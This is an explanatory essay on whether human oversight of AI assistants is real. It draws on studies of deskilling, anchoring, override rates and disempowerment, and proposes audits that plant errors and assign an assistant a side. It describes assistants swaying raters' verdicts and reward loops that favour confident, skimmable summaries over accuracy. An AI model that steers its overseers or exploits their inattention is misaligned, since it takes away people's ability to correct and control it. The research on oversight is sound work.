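Government offices have long used algorithms to sort people, usually with an official who can overrule the result. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to place unemployed people in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, and official figures showed that they had done so in 0.58% of cases (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, 2015).

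It is tempting to conclude that the clerks were rubber stamps. They may have been, and accounts of the system mention lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. But the figure alone does not show it. Let *w* be the share of profiles that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct profiles that clerks change by mistake. Then

override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

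Very different offices produce the same 0.58%:

| | Wrong profiles | Catch rate | Correct profiles changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful clerks | 0.58% | 100% | 0% | 0.58% |
| Poor system, passive clerks | 20% | 2.9% | 0% | 0.58% |
| Poor system, clerks who change profiles at random | 20% | 0.58% | 0.58% | 0.58% |

A researcher would need to know *w* to tell these offices apart, and so would need someone to assess a sample of cases independently. Even then, what counts as wrong depends partly on values, because whether a person should get training or be left to look for work alone depends on what the service is for. A clerk who disagreed with the computer might also have obtained a different profile without an override, by recording an interview answer differently.

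A high override rate would be no more conclusive. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that people sometimes reject automation after seeing it make errors. Such people may overrule good results as well as bad ones.

The clerks' power was also limited to individual cases. They could move a person to another profile, but they could not change the three profiles or the questions used to calculate the score. If a clerk thought the questions missed what mattered, overruling the computer, even repeatedly, would not have changed how it assessed the next person.

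### Skill before and after the arrival of AI

A person who can overrule an AI also needs the skill to judge when to do so. Two studies suggest that using AI can weaken that skill or stop it from developing.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI system to spot growths in the bowel during some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

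The difference is probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But nobody assigned patients or periods at random, and a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. They may have kept the skill but looked less carefully once they were used to having help. The result for the patient is the same, but doctors should recover a habit of attention faster than a lost skill.

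The study also measured how well doctors work alone, which is not quite the same as how well they supervise the AI. Nobody measured how often they noticed a growth the AI had missed. Doctors who relied on the system might be worse at this, or they might have learned where it tends to fail.

People who are still learning a skill may never acquire it if they rely on AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The assistant saved them about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising a coding agent needs most.

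How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or who questioned the code it gave them, scored 65% or more on average, while those who mostly let it do the work averaged below 40%. The programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions and also scored higher. The trial covered only one session, and some of the gap might close with practice.

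Both studies concern tasks with right answers, and neither measured whether people who delegate become less able to form preferences. That loss would be harder to detect. The growths a doctor misses can be counted, but there is no similar measure for a reader who never worked out what they like because they always let an assistant assess novels.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine can do, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared in the rare cases where they have to take over.

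Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. People using an agent have to supervise it while pursuing their own goal, which means following a plan with many steps and a lot of text. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests people stop reading what they approve. Programmers become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review, and beginners may never learn enough to review it.

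If developers count approvals as evidence of success when building a reward model, a tired supervisor's quick approval rewards whatever prompted it, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training would then produce more such summaries, which would make the next supervisor less attentive, even if no developer intended this.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to three reasonable objections. The first is that users learned how far to trust search engines and may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorise the action. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and these are the abilities in question. The third is that supervision will matter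 less as AI becomes better aligned. They reply that alignment methods based on human ratings need raters who are paying attention.

The individual steps are plausible, but the evidence for the whole chain is thin. Some of it is programmers' own descriptions of how dull and distant their work has become. Some comes from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which doesn't show that they had become worse supervisors. The argument also combines temporary fatigue with a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. Testing the central claim would require following the same supervisors for months, varying how much they use agents, and measuring their catch rates throughout.

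Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe another loop, which would operate even if every rater were attentive. Developers train models on what people write and choose, and models increasingly influence both. Developers can keep data from before the spread of AI, or pay people for new writing and filter out text that a model produced. These measures keep machine-written text out of a data set, but the people who supply the new data have been using AI too. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that nobody has studied the full loop. They also think that varied models, varied users and distrust of algorithms could weaken it.

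### From individual decisions to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what would happen if delegation spread through a whole society. They hypothesise that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, which gives people influence too, and the researchers think this dependence matters more than most of us realise. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Shops stock coffee that people like because those people can pay for it, and most can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies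 that insist on close human supervision may lose out to companies that don't, and both kinds of influence weaken.

People might remain well off for a long time even as they direct a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and other basics. They expect people would find it hard to organise against either, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politics and culture.

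Their argument has six steps, and the records of use bear on only two of them:

| Step | Evidence from the records of use |
|---|---|
| 1. Institutions broadly serve people, but not automatically | None |
| 2. They do so because people steer them and because they depend on people's work and thought | None |
| 3. As that dependence falls, so does people's influence | Partial: people hand over many decisions, but the effect on their influence is unknown |
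| 4. AI follows harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Weak: users approve of some risky conversations, but the reward model tested did not favour them |
| 5. Problems in one institution spread to others | None |
| 6. People end up unable to influence what happens | None |

On the third step, people in the coding sessions left most execution decisions to an agent, and some people in the conversations also asked for moral verdicts. Neither set of records shows that the results serve people less well. The accountant who directed a script without knowing Python probably had more influence over the result than before. The skill studies give a reason to worry about the long run, because people who lose or never gain the ability to judge the work would find it harder to take back the decisions they delegated.

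Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual delegation could lead to the larger problem. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with other people who use AI. If those who defer most to an assistant also work faster and win more business, then more and more work will reflect the assistant's judgement, even though a person signs off on all of it. (The two papers are not independent, since Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both.) Researchers could separately check whether deferring changes the values that the work expresses and whether it helps people work faster and win more business. The October trial supports the first claim, at least for an agent that argues for one side. Testing the second would require following competing firms or teams over time, which is not possible with a one-hour task or a week of chat logs.

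## Trials of ways to keep a person's judgement independent

How much people defer to an assistant may depend partly on when and how they see its judgements, so changing the timing or format could help people judge independently. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly in medicine and programming, where someone can tell whether the final verdict is right.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

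The simplest change is to have people record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for people who supervise AI agents. They write that it prevents anchoring and leaves a record of what each person thought beforehand.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In some conditions, a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In others, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. On meals the AI got wrong, people who saw the suggestion at once identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three designs that held it back and 49% for people with no AI. Holding the suggestion back therefore closed a little under half of the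 accuracy gap between people who saw it at once and people with no AI.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than simply having to wait. Overall accuracy was almost the same whether people saw the AI's suggestion at once (56%) or later (57%). When they saw it later, they caught more of the AI's errors but seem to have made slightly worse use of it when it was right. They also found the slower designs more complex.

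Experts doing familiar work showed a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, and those who judged the X-ray before seeing it did so 65% of the time. On the less ambiguous findings, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The differences are small and the groups had only 8 and 11 people, but the results are consistent with Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

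Judging each X-ray before seeing the AI's answer took the radiologists no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But they then changed only about 5% of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them, so they kept their independence partly by ignoring a system that was more accurate than they were.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but accepted the AI's alternative in 79% of disagreements. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. Switching helped overall because the AI was usually right, but the result also shows that people may readily give up an answer even after committing to it.

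### A trial with an AI that kept getting worse

Readily giving up one's own answer for the AI's is dangerous if the AI has stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects against this, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The 48 participants, described as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered alone and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

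Judging before seeing the AI's answer made no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings. On these, people who judged first caught the AI's error 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw its answer first.

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is right. Let *p* be the share of the AI's errors that people judge correctly at first, and *s* the share of those correct answers that they give up after seeing the AI's. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI agrees with, then

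catch rate = p × (1 − s)

Judging before seeing the AI's answer protects people's first judgements from its influence, but does nothing to stop them from abandoning correct judgements afterwards. For example, if the participants had first judged about 80% of the last ten recordings correctly, a catch rate of 52% would mean they gave up about a third of their correct answers.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest why they might have done so. In the group that judged first, people grew less confident in their first answers as the trial went on, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They may have taken each disagreement with the AI as evidence that they were wrong, especially after reading that it was 96% accurate. Only 12.5% of all participants reported the AI's decline without prompting.

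The trial shows that recording a view first is an unreliable safeguard, and that "prevents" is too strong a word for its effect on anchoring. It is much weaker evidence that judging first does harm. The scores varied so much within each group that the 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain it. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different sound, as a further sign of malfunction, so they cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors.

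The AI can also defer to the person. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with an AI. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen the physician's three diagnoses included all of them in its own answer 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely 3% of the time. Physicians could easily mistake the AI's agreement after seeing their diagnoses for confirmation. Bihorac suggests that the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's.

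These trials all concern questions of fact. The nearest evidence on values comes from the farming trial, where analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued against it still switched 60% of the time. Nobody assigned them to state a preference first, so the figure does not measure the effect of judging first. But it gives little reason to expect that judging first would protect people's preferences more than it protected the physicians' judgements.

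Having people judge before they see the assistant's judgement may still help a developer who keeps those first judgements. If people then defer to the assistant, the developer can see how far they moved and train on their original judgements. This would preserve people's influence over the system, but it would also keep errors that the assistant would have corrected and record arbitrary answers from people who had no view before they were asked.

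The larger drawback is that people have to do the evaluation themselves. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a document-review tool that makes reviewers complete their own assessment before it shows them the AI's. The demonstration uses a single research paper, which a reviewer can read in full. Someone who needs an assistant because they cannot read thousands of novels could only make their own assessment first for a small sample.

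### Evidence or opposing arguments in place of a recommendation

If an assistant withholds its recommendation, people have nothing to defer to. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, quoted evidence helped raters only when the AI's reasoning and verdict were hidden. Showing evidence alongside a verdict seems to work less well. Bihorac describes a 2023 study in which a deliberately biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 American clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used restored little of that accuracy.

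Showing people several answers instead of one has not clearly helped either. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate than physicians with no AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 9 points better. Results for opposing arguments are mixed. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised people's accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but seeing two opposing outputs did not help Jain and colleagues' raters.

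Opposing arguments seem best suited to reducing the lean effect, which accuracy does not measure. The analysts in the farming trial heard a good case for one option and nothing comparable for the other. Hearing both cases should reduce the effect and so restore some of the person's influence over the verdict, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

The reduction would have to be large. Suppose again that 60% of raters would choose A over B after a fair hearing, and that raters whom the assistant doesn't sway divide the same way. If the lean effect is *L* and the assistant favours B, the share choosing A is

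0.6 × (1 − L)

Halving the lean effect from 72 points to 36 would leave only 38% choosing A. A would keep its majority only if the effect fell below about 17 points. An assistant that argues one side slightly better, or always puts the same side last, might well have a larger effect than that.

Somebody also has to choose the two sides. An assistant could make equally strong cases for a quick, spare novel and a slow, ornate one without mentioning whether either one is funny.

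### Checks that could reveal a fault

Advice to "check the AI's work" is useful only if people know what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the checks that participants had to run. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functionality.

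They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not show this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got:

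| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the remaining two defects without this kind of targeted check. A reminder to check would have helped with at most the six tasks where nobody did anything extra. In far more tasks, people did check but missed the defect, because they reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In another five tasks, they misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen.

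After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and the effect of a warning may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from only six people.

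Better checking probably takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

Mitchell and colleagues propose asking supervisors questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments, but their study did not test any prompts. Bihorac describes the closest trial, which involved medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request, while another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week later, without AI, 24.6% of those who had started with the questions solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked alone throughout. These results are promising at most, because they come from a single test case and cover only 389 of the 496 students.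 They suggest that good questions can improve understanding, and that working alone may not.

General training seems to protect judgement less. Bihorac also reports a trial in Pakistan in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. Those whose AI gave some flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was accurate throughout.

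A check can also expose a value judgement, though it can't show that the judgement is wrong. An analyst in the farming trial could have rerun the estimate with more weight on larger producers. If the recommendation had changed, the analyst would have known that it depended on how the producers were weighted, and could have asked the board about that. But somebody has to think of that check, and if the assistant suggests the checks, its suggestions also determine which value judgements are exposed.

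### Writing the rules first

People can also do their part before the AI starts. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system for testing AI agents that works this way, under the name "Human-on-the-Bridge". An expert sets the goals, the priorities among measures and the scoring rules. AI models then run the tests, score the results and write the report, and the expert does not review every response. This saves much of the expert's time and comes close to the original proposal. The experiments compare agents in four domains and compare large testing models with a small one. Measuring the expert's influence would require giving the system to experts who want different things.

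In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting list shared roughly half its ideas with the constitution Anthropic had written itself, but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each document. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and their answers reflected similar political views, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test.

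This is evidence about values, which the other remedies mostly lack. Training on different principles produced a measurably different model, so the people who wrote the principles had some influence. But the effect was modest, and the researchers made choices of their own, such as which similar statements to merge and how to word them for training. People who agreed to a principle also might not recognise the model's answers as what they had meant by it.

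In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. It reported that the rankings largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not.

The main objection to writing rules in advance is that people discover many of their criteria only by looking at outputs, as the studies of criteria drift found. For example, a reader who asks for a coherent plot may not have considered books whose narrator lies. An AI grader with fixed rules will reject every such book, and the reader will never see them. Writing the rules gives people influence at the start, but they can correct or revise the rules later only if they see what the rules do.

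Some tools make it easy to revise criteria. The document-review tool, for instance, lets users add or change them and keeps each version. But users have little reason to revise their criteria unless they keep reading some of the work the AI grades. The story-writing experiment by Ye and Benton suggests that they may need to read only a little, although the expert in that experiment was itself an AI. The sample they read would have to include work the grader rejected, or they would revise their criteria to suit only the work it had accepted.

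## How to audit whether oversight is substantive

These remedies help some people on some tasks, so developers need to test them with their own raters and assistants. An audit can do this by changing one part of a real evaluation process at a time and checking whether the verdicts change as they should. The developer could run the audit, as could an outside assessor with access to the raters and permission to alter the assistant's reports. Correction, influence, understanding and revision each need a separate test. Figures that the process already produces are easier to use, but they can look good even when people control very little.

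### Why the usual indicators are weak evidence

High agreement with the assistant can be a misleading sign of oversight, because raters who approve every report unread will agree with it perfectly. It can also mislead when people do read. In Schroeder and colleagues' labelling study, people's labels matched GPT-4's far more closely after they saw its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels had not changed.

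A low override rate is ambiguous, as the Polish job centres showed, and a high one may not mean much either. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts who investigate possible cyberattacks with an AI that drafts a report on each alert. Analysts who deleted the AI's recommendation still kept a median of 94.2% of its draft, compared with 97.2% for those who kept the recommendation. The analysts may have checked the evidence and found it sound, and they did exercise judgement elsewhere, closing as harmless 26 of the 40 alerts that the AI called uncertain. But if the AI had overlooked a crucial log file, an analyst who relied on the draft would have missed it too, and deleting the recommendation would still have counted as an override. When the AI found nothing wrong, its report contained no recommendation to delete, so counting deletions would miss any attack that the AI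 had wrongly dismissed.

Confidence did not track performance in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. After participants saw their first results, they fixed far more of the hidden defects, but their average confidence barely changed (4.17 out of 5 before and 4.09 after). Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. However, people who generally rated themselves highly were not more thorough than others, so these ratings can't identify which people are careful.

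A sense of ownership isn't reliable evidence of substantive oversight either. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a survey of students who built software with AI agents, 52% agreed that they had chosen the main decisions in the code, while some students described accepting code without reading it. Students who had read more of the agent's code tended to feel more ownership, but ownership was about as strongly associated with general acceptance of coding agents. Questionnaires on control have a similar weakness. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) asked participants whether they felt in control of the process, could choose which suggestions to use, and felt constrained by the system. An analyst in the October 2026 farming trial could have adopted every option selected by coin flip and still truthfully given the most favorable answer to all three questions.

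The number of errors caught can stay steady while oversight gets worse. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that institutions observe only the errors their reviewers detect. Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 reports, 2% are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. The developer sees 100 errors, and another 100 get through. If the number of reports doubles and hurried reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors, the developer still sees 100, but 300 get through. An audit therefore has to run at the normal workload.

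### Planting wrong subtask judgements

To test whether raters correct the assistant's mistakes, the assessor starts with cases for which experts have already settled the right verdict. The assessor changes one subtask judgement in some of the assistant's reports, for example by describing a contradictory ending as consistent. The change must be serious enough that anyone who relied on it would reach the wrong verdict. Randomly chosen raters judge the cases with the reports, and the rest judge the same cases without them. The assessor then compares how often each group reaches the right verdict on the cases with altered reports. Most reports should stay unaltered so that the assessor can also measure how often raters reject correct ones.

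Both groups need the same cases because errors vary in difficulty. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the defect 8% of the time in one programming task and 75% in another. People also need to be assigned to the groups at random because their skill varies. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

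The number of planted errors needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shi and colleagues found catch rates of about 37% without suggested answers and 21% with them. Telling those apart takes

7.84 × 0.399 / 0.0256 ≈ 120

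planted errors per group. If help lowered the rate only to 29%, the assessor would need about 540. The formula also treats every verdict as independent, but one rater's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If each rater sees ten planted errors and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the requirement almost doubles, to about 230. And because Shi and colleagues' figures are for groups of three raters voting, an audit of such groups would need three verdicts for each planted error.

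If an assistant is wrong in 5% of cases, experts would have to check about 2,400 cases to find 120 of its mistakes. An assessor can avoid this by planting mistakes, but the assistant's past mistakes are still the best models for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second check is useful only for catching what the first check missed. Suppose an assistant misses 10% of flaws, and people working alone miss 30%. If their misses were unrelated, 3% of flaws would escape both. If people miss 80% of the flaws that the assistant misses, 8% escape both. Planting errors that the assistant would never make could therefore overstate how many of its real mistakes people catch.

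### How many clean audits show that a check is unnecessary

A developer may also want to show that the assistant is reliable enough at a subtask, such as checking spelling, that people can stop checking its work. The assessor then audits a random sample of the assistant's real judgements. If the assistant's true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *k* audits is (1 − q)ᵏ. That falls to 5% when *k* is about 3/q, so ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 audits with no errors. An assessor who wants to allow for one error must plan for about 4.7/q audits. An assessor who would spot only half of the errors needs about 6/q audits without finding any.

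Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests a way to choose *q*. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

(average time to find an error) / (cost of missing it − cost of repairing it)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with a missed one takes 600, the threshold is about 0.85%, which takes 352 clean audits to establish. The result applies only to that kind of task. It also assumes that someone can recognise an error, so clean audits can't show that people may stop judging whether the prose is beautiful.

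Raters' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy also affect how much they check. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. An assessor should therefore tell raters whatever the developer normally tells them about the assistant.

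### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports already run a test much like this. Threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and that people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace an image that nearly every screener spots, and may reassess one that screeners often miss to see whether it is unrealistically hard.

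The images also show how planted errors can be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport. Screeners there normally spotted 88% of them. But 34% of the images had a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Nobody knows how much this raised the 88%, but screeners could learn to look for the faults instead of the weapons. A developer could check for this by mixing planted errors with the assistant's real ones and asking experienced raters to tell them apart.

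Screeners do much worse in some other tests. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. GAO notes that the undercover tests also probed equipment and procedures, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

GAO describes covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through airport security. Screeners did worse when a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports than when local TSA staff ran them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the results with the airports. A developer's own audit could also be too generous if the people being tested know about it, so outsiders should repeat part of it.

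Raters also learn to recognize planted errors over time. According to TSA's web page *Covert Testing*, testers design harder tests when officers begin to spot the existing ones consistently. Frequent planted errors may also keep raters unusually alert, which would make an audit overstate how many errors they normally catch. With one planted error in every 50 reports, an audit needs 6,000 reports to include 120 planted errors. Airports reduce this problem by making the test a routine part of screening, so any extra alertness should last as long as the test does.

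### Changing the assistant's lean and the rater's instructions

An assessor can't plant an error in a judgement of taste, so the influence test needs items on which independent experts agree that either option is defensible. For each item, the assessor flips a coin to choose which option the assistant will argue for, as in the October trial. The assessor should randomise the subtask judgements as well as the overall recommendation, because most of the agent's influence in that trial came through those earlier choices.

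The same items can show whether verdicts follow the person's aims. The assessor tells half the raters to choose for readers who want a funny novel and half for readers who want a fast one, independently of the coin flip. The assistant should not see these instructions. If it did, verdicts might follow them only because the assistant had followed them. The table gives the share of raters who choose the funnier of two novels in two invented processes:

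| Rater's instructions | Assistant favours | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | Funny novel | 85% | 85% |
| Funny | Fast novel | 75% | 25% |
| Fast | Funny novel | 25% | 75% |
| Fast | Fast novel | 15% | 15% |

In process 1, changing the instructions shifts the share by 60 points on average, and changing the assistant's lean shifts it by 10. In process 2, the instructions shift it by 10 points and the lean by 60. The first and last rows, where the assistant's lean matches the rater's aim, are the same for both processes, so an assessor who looked only at such cases could not tell the processes apart.

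A lean effect of about 17 percentage points is enough to eliminate a 60% majority. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 130 verdicts for each lean. If both sets of 130 verdicts split identically, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would still run from −12 to +12 points, so the assessor could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

This test measures how easily the assistant could sway people, not how much it normally does. To estimate its normal influence, the assessor can compare raters who use the unmodified assistant with raters who see an equally good case for each option. Instructions are also only a stand-in for values, since people can follow a brief they don't care about. Recruiting people with different tastes would be more realistic, but the assessor would have to measure those tastes before the raters worked with the assistant.

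### Predicting verdicts and explaining them from memory

To test understanding, the assessor gives raters new manuscripts and asks them to predict the assistant's verdicts. If the assistant passes half of the manuscripts, guessing scores 50% on average. About 30 predictions are then enough to distinguish someone who is right 75% of the time from someone who is guessing. A second group should make the same predictions without having seen the assistant's reports. If they do just as well, the cases were too obvious to show whether the raters had learned anything about how the assistant judges. None of the experiments on assisted judgement described earlier included such a test, so there is no established standard for a good score.

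Raters should also explain past verdicts without the assistant's text in front of them. That alone is not enough, because most analysts in the October trial could repeat the agent's arguments from memory. The assessor can test an explanation by giving it to someone who has never used the assistant and asking them to predict new verdicts from it. A specific explanation, such as "It fails any book whose ending contradicts the middle, however good the prose", would help them much more than a vague one like "Strong narrative drive".

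An auditor can also ask the rater what single change to a manuscript would have reversed the verdict, make that change, and run the assistant again. This test is harder to pass by repeating phrases, and its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

### Following a change through to the trained system

The assessor starts the revision test by checking the records to find out who last changed the criteria or the division into subtasks, and which version of the trained system first used the change. If nobody has changed either, people may have been satisfied with them or unable to change them. Edits to individual answers don't count. In Shi and colleagues' study, for example, raters could edit the answers to subtasks, but a model had determined what the subtasks were.

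The assessor then asks a rater to make a real change, such as adding humour to the list of qualities. Scoring a fixed set of manuscripts with the old and new lists shows whether verdicts change. To find out whether the system changes, the developer trains one copy with each list, and readers who don't know which is which compare the novels the two copies write. A third copy, trained again with the old list, shows how much two training runs differ by chance. Ideally, the rater picks a change the developer would not have made, because otherwise the developer's wishes could explain the result.

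This is the most expensive of the four tests, and a developer may only be able to afford it for a small model. Without it, raters could spend months refining criteria that are never used in training. GAO found a similar gap at TSA, which sent airports recommendations after each six-month round of covert tests but neither required them to act nor tracked whether they did.

### Work that nobody can judge alone

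When work is too long or technical for anyone to judge unaided, the comparison in the correction test is not informative, because any assistant will seem to help if people working alone catch almost nothing. The assessor can still insert a flaw into work known to be sound, such as a large program with thorough tests. They will know where the flaw is even if they could never have found it by reading, and they can report the assisted catch rate on its own.

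Auditors can only insert the kinds of flaws they can think of, and the assistant's real mistakes may be stranger. They could use smaller versions of the task to compare results with those of unaided raters, but people who catch errors in a short story may not catch them across a thousand novels. The influence test is less affected because it needs no right answer, though someone still has to judge that both options are defensible. An audit of very advanced work might therefore provide convincing evidence that an assistant sways people, but little evidence about whether they would notice its mistakes.

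### What to tell the raters

The influence test works best on people who don't know that the assistant has been assigned a side. Keeping this from the analysts in the October trial put no real farmers at risk, because the cooperative was fictional. In a live process, the same secret instruction could change which loan applicant or patient gets help. It could also leave raters with opinions that the assistant was assigned by coin flip to promote.

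Most of this harm is avoidable. The assessor can use copies of cases that are already closed and keep the test verdicts out of the training data. When raters start the job, the developer can tell them that some reports will contain planted errors or favor an assigned side, without saying which ones. After the test, the assessor can tell each rater which side the assistant was assigned and show them the best case for the other. Baggage screeners similarly know that some threats are fictional but not which bags will contain them.

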